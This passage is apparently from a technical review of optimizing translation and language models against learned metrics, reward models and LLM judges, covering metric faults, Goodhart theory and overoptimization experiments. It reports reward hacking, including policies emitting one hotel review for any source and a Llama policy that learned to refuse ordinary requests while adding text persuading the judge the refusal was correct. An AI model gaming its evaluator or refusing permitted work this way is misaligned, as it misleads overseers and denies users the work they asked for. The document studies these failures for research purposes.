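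COMET was designed to compare a translation with a human reference, but MBR decoding uses it to compare a translation with other samples. The researchers therefore repeated the test with real references. All the deductions grew, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. In an earlier WMT test, COMET had usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. The number was the main difference within each of those pairs, so even a small deduction could put the correct translation first. When MBR decoding chooses from a pool of imperfect candidates, the size of the deduction determines which one it selects.

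The researchers also tried to repair COMET. They added about 61,000 examples with damaged numbers and names to its roughly 640,000 training examples, and subtracted a penalty from the human score of each damaged example. With the largest penalty, the match on numbers rose from 90.3% to 92.7% into English and from 89.1% to 90.2% into German. The match on names into German rose from 54.2% to 60.5%. But the repaired metric still did worse than the two lexical metrics in six of eight comparisons and was still rather insensitive to substituted digits.

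Retraining COMET changed its average system-level correlation with human ratings by no more than 0.006, so a team comparing the two versions on that measure alone would have had no reason to choose the retrained one. The study covers one language pair and fairly weak translation models, which make more number errors than current ones. But a model can still easily produce a wrong number, and training a policy on the original COMET would have done little to discourage that error.

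### What human raters thought of the chosen translations

None of this shows that people would dislike translations chosen with a neural metric. Freitag and colleagues tested whether people would, using a larger English–German model, 1,000 samples per sentence, and professional translators who marked errors using MQM. The table gives their English-to-German results, where a lower MQM score means fewer or less serious errors.

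| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Choosing translations with BLEURT lowered the BLEU score by nearly nine points, but the professionals found significantly fewer errors. Major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. A team that relied on BLEU would have rejected a real improvement. For German to English, where beam search already made few errors, the MQM score fell only from 0.35 to 0.27.

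BLEURT also exaggerated the improvement. It scored the chosen translations above the human translation (79.0 to 75.6), but the professionals gave them an error score more than four times as high as the human translation's. BLEURT was good for choosing between candidates but had become a poor measure of the chosen translations' quality.

The result depended on the quality of the candidates. When Freitag's team repeated the experiment with a translation model a quarter of the size, choosing translations with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5. But professionals rated these translations 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.31 for beam search. With the larger model, the same method had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67.

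QE reranking did badly even with the larger model. Selecting translations with the 2020 version of COMET-QE raised their score on that metric from 36.0 to 60.6, far above the human translation's 39.7, but lowered the professionals' rating from 4.47 to 4.05. With the 2021 version, the professionals' rating fell to 3.44. Some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. The pool contained poor samples, and QE reranking did not compare them with the other candidates.

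*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) covers more language pairs and a third method, tuned reranking. This method scores each translation by a weighted sum of four QE metrics and its log-probability, using the weights that gave the best COMET scores on a separate set of translations. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Method | English to German, large model | English to Russian, large model | English to German, small model | English to French, small model |
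|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |

Tuned reranking scored higher than beam search in all four settings, and MBR decoding did so in three. Both methods' gains were statistically significant only with the small models. Reranking with COMET-QE alone scored lower than beam search in all four settings, even though its COMET score rose in each one. Professional MQM annotators agreed about the Russian translations, finding 49 critical errors with beam search, 80 with COMET-QE reranking and 45 with tuned reranking. In the MQM ratings for German, however, MBR decoding with COMET did slightly worse than beam search.

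QE reranking can work with a better metric and a cleaner pool of candidates. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) used a QE version of MetricX to choose among 256 candidates, sampled with a method that excludes very improbable words. For English-to-German translation, the MQM error score fell from 1.42 with beam search to 1.29 with reranking. Their metric, sampling method and number of candidates all differed from those in the earlier study, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

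### How a faulty metric can still improve translations

A metric with a serious fault can still be useful for selection if candidates rarely trigger the fault. Suppose a metric's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality on ordinary translations, but one candidate in a thousand contains an error that always earns it the highest score. Suppose also that these candidates are five standard deviations worse than average. The table gives the expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate, in standard deviations relative to the average candidate, if ordinary scores and quality are normally distributed.

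| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains the fault | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | +0.5 |
| 30 | 3% | +0.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.7 |

People would be right to prefer the translations the metric chooses from 8 or 30 candidates, and they would probably never notice the fault, but the same metric gives disastrous results with 1,000 candidates. A successful trial therefore supports using a metric only with about the same number of candidates, from a similar model. Rare faults also have to be counted separately, because the average rating can rise while a few translations become dangerous.

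This example fits QE reranking better than MBR decoding, where a faulty candidate must also score well against the other candidates as references. That is probably one reason BLEURT could choose among 1,000 samples without much harm. Training removes this protection if the model learns to produce the fault itself, because the fault then appears constantly in the translations the metric scores.

### Training on BLEU and BLEURT

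Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced a way to train a translation model directly on a metric. For each source sentence $x$, the method takes a set of translations $S$ and minimizes their expected loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(y,y^*)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y^*$ is the human reference, and $\Delta$ is the loss, for example 1 minus the BLEU score of the sentence. If two translations have losses of 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 60% and 40%, the risk is 0.54. Moving ten percentage points of probability to the better translation lowers the risk to 0.50. The system in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 20 samples per sentence.

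Early results with BLEU as the objective were disappointing but not harmful. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation, but human raters saw almost no difference in side-by-side comparisons. The paper suggests that 500 examples may have been too few, that the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too small to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger baselines.

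BLEU limits how far a model can go wrong, because a model can score highly only by reproducing the reference's words. A neural metric gives a model more freedom. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes models trained to translate into English using BLEURT as the reward. BLEU scores fell in three of four language pairs, with the largest drop, from 28.8 to 20.8, in translations from Japanese. Crowd workers compared translations in three of the pairs and found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning, although the gains in accuracy were uneven. The sample was small, with 50 comparisons for each pair of models, but it again suggests that a lower BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean worse translations.

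In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied minimum risk training with several metrics in six language directions, using 12 candidates per sentence. For translation into English, training on BLEURT left the other metrics stable or improved them. From English to German, it raised the BLEURT score by 15%, but every other metric collapsed. The best BLEURT score came after 5,750 updates, compared with 550 for the model trained on COMET.

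The German model had learned to output a hotel review for many different source sentences. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test translations. The review praises the hotel's location twice and calls the staff "hilfehilfsbereit", a non-word meaning roughly "helphelpful". BLEURT scored it at 0.87 when the reference was "123", at 0.90 when it was "a", and at 0.83 when it was a sentence about sunshine. Such a text is called a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference is.

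BARTScore is a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text. A German-to-English model trained to optimize it produced long strings of "Mallorca!" that, like the hotel review, had nothing to do with the source.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the German translation model's training data, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences leniently because of related data, and that BARTScore overrates simple repetition because it gives higher scores to probable text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. A challenge set would have been unlikely to include the review, because no one would expect it as a translation of "123".

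Two changes prevented the collapse. One was to mix the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards matching the words of the human reference. Giving each about half the weight worked best. The other was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on both metrics.

The repetition stopped when the model was trained with either pair of metrics instead of BLEURT alone. With BLEURT alone, the entropy of the test translations was 6.58 bits, about the same as if the model had chosen evenly from 96 sentences. With either pair, it was 11.55 bits, so almost every translation was different. Entropy can be calculated by counting identical translations, which takes almost no compute and doesn't require another learned evaluator. But it shows only that the outputs vary. The evidence that their quality also improved comes from other metrics,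 which could share faults with the ones used in training.

### QE scores as rewards

Both of these repairs relied on human reference translations. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on QE scores, which need only source texts. In each round, the model translated 1,024 sentences eight times each, then trained on the translation of each sentence that a QE metric scored highest. They ran ten rounds with Llama 2 7B, a general language model, and 20 rounds with NLLB-200 1.3B, a dedicated translation model.

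Each choice is only best-of-8, but the effect compounds over rounds. The fault from the earlier example appears in one candidate per thousand and always wins. If the model reproduced the winners perfectly, the fault would appear in 0.8% of its translations after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real models learn more slowly, but the pattern is similar. In He and colleagues' training runs, some errors stayed rare for most of the training and then increased suddenly, so a team that read only the early outputs could have missed them.

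The most common failures were translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language. One Chinese source is just a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The QE metric gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a German translation.

When one of the QE metrics was the reward, the two models had very different overall results. The table shows average BLEURT scores for four language directions involving Ukrainian.

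| Model | Before training | After training on the QE score | With the length and language checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB-200 1.3B | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The same metric worked very well as a reward for one model and very badly for the other, NLLB. But NLLB was also optimized much harder, with twice as many rounds and ten times the learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the training. It does show that a team can't certify a metric as a reward without specifying the model and how hard it will train. A team relying on COMET would have missed the failure, because NLLB's average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 even though its translations were often in the wrong language.

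The fix was to reject any candidate that was in the wrong language or unusually long or short relative to the source. As the table shows, this substantially improved NLLB's results but made no real difference to Llama 2's. A program can check the rule with little compute and no learned evaluator, but the rule came from reading failed outputs, so it covers only the kinds of failure found in them. An invented statement of normal length in the right language would still pass, and automatic language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data.

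Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations from before and after training with the rule. The later version was at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Because these figures include ties, they show that training rarely made translations worse, but show less clearly how often it improved them. The translators didn't rate the Ukrainian directions, where the original failure was most severe.

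### Learning once from selected translations

Finkelstein and colleagues used a milder form of training. They drew 256 candidates for each source sentence from a fixed model, chose one with MBR decoding or QE reranking, and fine-tuned a translation model on the chosen translations. The metric therefore never scored the outputs of a model that had already adapted to it, and a fault could not grow from round to round. After training, the model used ordinary beam search, which takes far less computation than scoring 256 candidates for every sentence.

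Professional translators rated five of the English-to-German systems using MQM.

| System | MQM error score |
|---|---|
| Original model with beam search | 1.42 |
| Original model with QE reranking | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuned on human translations | 1.18 |
| Then fine-tuned on its own QE-selected translations | 1.10 |
| Or fine-tuned on QE-selected translations from PaLM 2 | 1.09 |

Both forms of metric-based fine-tuning followed training on about 30,000 human translations, and both reduced the errors further. The last system could also have gained from a stronger teacher, since PaLM 2 was Google's large language model at the time. The second-to-last system is better evidence about the metric, because it learned only from translations by a model of the same size. Fine-tuning the original model on its own beam search translations lowered its score on a separate COMET metric, while fine-tuning it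 on translations chosen by the QE metric raised that score. The gain therefore came from the selection, and not just from extra training.

The human rankings matched those of the separate COMET metric, which is encouraging, but the differences between the last three systems are small and the professionals rated only one language pair. From English to Japanese, fine-tuning on 1,000 QE-selected translations scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on 1,000 human translations (51.4 against 51.0), but these are COMET scores, not human ratings.

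### Metrics and judges in recent training

Current methods often build metrics into several stages of training. *CLewR* (Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu, 2026) trained language models on pairs of better and worse translations. It measured the similarity of each pair by averaging BLEU, COMET-22 and METEOR, another lexical metric, and presented the least similar pairs first in every pass through the data. Because the metrics decide only the order here, training is much less likely to exploit their faults than if they were used as a reward. In one variant, BLEU and COMET also affect how strongly the model learns to avoid the worse translation.

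With one common training method, this ordering of the training data raised Gemma 2 9B's average COMET-22 score from 87.4 to 87.9, and its BLEU score from 33.5 to 36.2, when translating from English into six Romance languages. Dragomir and colleagues found that most of their improvements were statistically significant. But WMT25's data suggest that the COMET gain would need to be about four times as large for 80% confidence in a significant human preference. COMET also helped to order the training data, which is a mild form of metric interference, where the same metric is used both to improve a model and to measure the improvement.

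An evaluator can also explain what is wrong with a translation. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write an analysis of a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. During training, the model compared two translations and earned a reward only if it ranked them as people had. But if people score two translations 100 and 0, a model that scores them 100 and 99 has ranked them correctly while treating a useless translation as nearly perfect. The reward was therefore reduced when the model's scores were far from the human ones. This addresses the kind of fault that Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET, which lowered its score for a serious error, but by far too little.

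A second program then used the written analysis to revise the translation. According to Tan and colleagues, revision improved the output of several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 11 language pairs, although the evaluator was trained on only two. A single revision is again fairly mild optimization. When the evaluator approves a bad translation, a developer can also read its written criticism, though the explanation may not be the real reason for the score.

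The yearly WMT contest includes human evaluation of translation systems, some of them tuned on COMET. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them from participants, with professional annotators for half of the language pairs. The results show how good the finished systems are, but they can't isolate the effect of tuning on a metric, because teams also use different data, models and prompts. Isolating that effect requires human ratings of the same model before and after tuning.

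Google's developers combined five quite different rewards to train TranslateGemma. Human ratings of the largest model improved in most language pairs but declined from Japanese to English because it mistranslated names. In 2022, COMET also deducted too little for errors in names, although nobody has shown that the rewards caused TranslateGemma's errors. The developers could test this by changing only the names in good translations of the same Japanese sentences and measuring how much each of the five rewards falls.

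## Why the gap between score and quality grows under optimization

Optimizing translations for a metric sometimes improved them and sometimes ruined them. If an evaluator's errors were random, optimization would always improve quality, though by less than it raised the score. Quality can fall only if the errors follow a pattern that optimization can exploit.

### Independent errors reduce the gain but don't reverse it

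Take the earlier description of a score, $s = q + e$, and suppose that quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. An output whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average then has an expected quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above average. In best-of-n sampling, the winner's score is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality, the expected true gain is

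$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain in quality}] = \rho\, m_n\, \sigma_q$$

The score rises by $m_n \sigma_q / \rho$, which is more than quality rises. The table shows both increases for a correlation of 0.7, which means that quality and error vary by about the same amount. The last three columns are in standard deviations of quality.

| n | $m_n$ | Rise in score | Gain in quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
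| 4 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.04 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.63 | 2.27 | 2.36 |

As the team draws more samples, quality never falls, but it rises more slowly and the gap between score and quality keeps growing. Going from 16 samples to 256 adds only 0.74 standard deviations of quality.

### How quality can fall

Optimization can produce outputs unlike any in the validation data. Suppose that replies to the woman's question about insulin improve by 1 point per 100 words up to 400 words, then lose 1 point per 100 words after that. If all the validation replies have between 100 and 400 words, an evaluator that gives 1 point per 100 words matches the raters' scores perfectly. A policy trained on it could learn to write 1,000 words, for a score of 10 but a true quality of −2, which is worse than any reply in the validation data.

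Errors can also depend on the kind of output. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which unbiased errors do harm. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right. For outputs within one standard deviation of the average, its scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but most of the very high scores go to ordinary outputs that happened to get large positive errors. As a result, raising the minimum score for selection from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of the selected outputs from 0.74 to 0.34.

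A few enormous errors can do even more damage. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. If the chance of an error above $t$ points under the starting policy is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1, that policy makes an error above 100 once in a million outputs. Raising that rate to once in a hundred outputs, with the policy otherwise unchanged, increases the average score by about 1.5 points, at a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.08 nats. Making errors above 10,000 once in ten thousand outputs gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.002 nats. With normal errors of the same spread, the increase would require a divergence of at least 1.5 nats.

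Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's average quality stays close to the starting policy's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. But they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

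The theorem about heavy tails shows that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. It also doesn't apply to bounded scores, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 9 or a rubric score from 0 to 1.

To check whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model, then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The two reward models they tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. Producing the best string they found in 1% of outputs would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out extreme errors. But they suspect that when optimization harms quality in practice, it is usually because error and quality are dependent, as in their counterexample.

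### What theory can promise about an imperfect evaluator

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when an incomplete evaluator can still be safe to maximize. It calls a score and the true reward hackable if one policy has a higher average score than another but a lower average true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the score can never lower the true reward.

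Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 even though it is worth twice as much to the owner. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, so the score is safe even though it omits the kitchen.

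That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else has an average score and an average true reward of 0.6. Another policy cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time. Its average score is lower, at 0.5, but its average true reward is higher, at 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes all small adjustments to the probabilities of some policy, a score that is never hackable must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy does each thing. Unless two linear functions rise in the same direction or one is constant, some change raises one and lowers the other. Language models choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the theorem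 covers them. Considering only policies that are already close to the best achievable doesn't avoid the problem.

If the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a safe score that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in this result, which fails if the policies differ along only a single line of behaviour. A team choosing between five finished models has a finite set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the team's own evaluator is safe.

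Hackability is a very strict standard because one tiny reversal between two policies is enough, even if no training run would reach them. Practically every learned evaluator therefore fails, good or bad. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, a hackable score may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A developer can test for that, but the definition doesn't count a run in which true reward peaks and then loses most of its gain.

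Another approach starts from the evaluator's average error. The relevant measure of harm is regret, which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define for policies within a fixed KL divergence $\lambda$ of the starting policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

$J$ is the average true reward, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all policies $\pi'$ within that divergence. Regret is 0 for the best of these policies and 1 for the worst.

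In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the validation data cover every possible output. But they also proved that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model reaches that level and a policy that is optimal for it still has high regret. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, and a reward model is exactly right except that it gives a 10 to one output whose quality is 0. If that output makes up one in a million validation samples, the average error is 0.00001 points. A policy that always produces that output gets a score of 10 with a quality of 0.

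This is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real reward models have such faults or whether training reaches them. It does mean that a team has to consider what the validation data contain when interpreting a validation error.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure carefully how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before quality falls. Having people judge so many outputs would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. Gao and colleagues used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against those. They could then see how the gold score changed as the smaller model's score rose.

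The gold score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimization, meaning optimization past the point where the evaluator's score still rises but true quality falls. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

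For best-of-n sampling, $m_n$ is about $1.3d$ over the range in the table, so independent normal errors would make true quality rise almost linearly with $d$, as the $\alpha$ term in the formula describes. The $\beta$ term bends the curve down, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from.

For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is half what the straight line would give. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, reached with about 148 samples. The gain falls to zero at four times that divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

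Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so quality peaked higher and at a greater divergence. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with reward model size, so size affected the peak mainly through $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a divergence of about 20 nats to about 106. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

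Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and far more before that score began to fall. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The two methods looked much more alike at the same reward model score.

The shape of the reinforcement learning curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula fitted much better than a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not prevent the fall in quality.

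Using a model as the gold standard limits what these curves show. Unlike human labels, the gold model's labels had no random disagreement. More importantly, the gold model had the same architecture as the smaller ones and may have shared their weaknesses. If a policy found an output that fooled both, the gold score would rise and the output would be counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also left out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They didn't expect policies as weak as theirs to manipulate the reward model, but warned that stronger ones might.

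### Training on rubrics

Recent experiments use LLM judges and rubrics as rewards for tasks such as medical advice and creative writing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in its main experiments, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then scored the trained model's answers using the same rubrics.

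With the weak judge, the medical model's training score kept rising, but its score on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

The researchers also calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. In a test before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria. That figure has a different denominator, but the rise during training shows that the policy increasingly got its extra reward from the judge's mistakes.

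The mistakes were fairly ordinary. Judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied what it required, or was on topic but not specific enough. If a criterion for the insulin question required an explanation of how to recognize and treat low blood sugar, a judge might accept a reply that explained only how to recognize it. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many. A team checking ordinary outputs before training could therefore have found these kinds of mistake, unlike the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded, but it could not have predicted how common they would become.

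Accurate judging did not eliminate the gap between score and quality. When the panel compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

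The gap probably grew because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by writing more, and the trained models did write longer answers with more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the panel's judges are all models that could share a bias. But LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones here is quite convincing.

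### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a 0.5 bonus if the answer contained a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The score without the bonus was the measure of quality.

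The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues relate the timing to how often the rewarded feature went with good answers at the start. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In the instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting the favoured words (odds ratio 1.09) at step 116, the format bias (0.86) at step 301 and self-praise (0.53) at step 478. On health questions, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words (0.57) at step 460.

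Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. If good answers tend to have a feature, training on quality makes the feature more common, and the policy then learns to produce it because it raises the score by itself. A bias towards such a feature does little harm to an evaluator's agreement with people on ordinary outputs, and may even improve it, so the biases that are hardest to detect in validation could be the ones that a policy exploits soonest.

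Exploitation also lowered performance on HealthBench. Training without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to general questions, some of the affected models showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge favored the same features.

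### Policies that fool the gold standard too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the synthetic design with newer models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers from 0 to 9. They used its ratings to train smaller judges, some of which wrote out their reasoning before scoring while others scored directly. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

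The gold scores of policies trained with the direct judges rose and then collapsed, while most of these policies reached the maximum training score of 9. Larger judges produced a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it. Giving this judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge but didn't prevent the fall either. These scores were bounded, so heavy tails can't explain the results.

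By gold score, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters held up much better. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, and more reasoning by the judge led to higher scores. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text persuading the judge that the refusal was correct. It did this in every output they read.

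The same behaviour inflated scores from a different judge on a different test. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the behaviour did not stop it from working.

The 2022 experiment could not detect this possibility. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, and probably acquired some of its weaknesses along with its standards. A reasoning judge trained without that material agreed with the gold judge about as well, but policies trained against it failed in the usual way, with a falling gold score. The gold-score curve looked better for the judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, but it was in one sense more dangerous, because only reading the outputs revealed the problem. Reasoning judges may still be better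 rewards in other settings, but this experiment can't show that they are.

### KL penalties

With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

so each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that ordinary answers all score 0.5 on a rubric, while one worthless answer, which starts with a probability of one in a million, scores 1. The table shows how often the best policy produces the worthless answer.

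| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 95% |

A strong penalty on changes to the model keeps a rare fault rare, but reducing the penalty's weight slightly below a critical value makes that fault the model's usual answer. The critical value depends on the fault's starting probability and its reward, neither of which the developer knows. A penalty strong enough to suppress every fault would also prevent most real improvement, because it applies equally to good and bad changes.

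Experiments have given little evidence that KL penalties fix this problem. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. They warned that this might depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest direct judge, and the gold score fell in a similar way each time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has. A penalty can still keep training stable and slow the policy's movement, which gives a team more time to notice a problem.

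### Stopping early

Stopping training when quality peaks would avoid the later decline, but the training score doesn't show when that peak occurs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, even when the panel's score had peaked long before. Early stopping therefore needs another measure of quality.

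That study proposes a measure that uses only the policy itself. The policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, although each setting had only one training run. The measure costs much less than the panel.

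The measure tracks how well the policy follows the rubric, so it can't detect faults in the rubric. With the stronger judge, the measure kept improving until the end, but the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. Liu and colleagues' experiment is even stronger evidence against relying on early stopping, because even the gold score gave no reason to stop.

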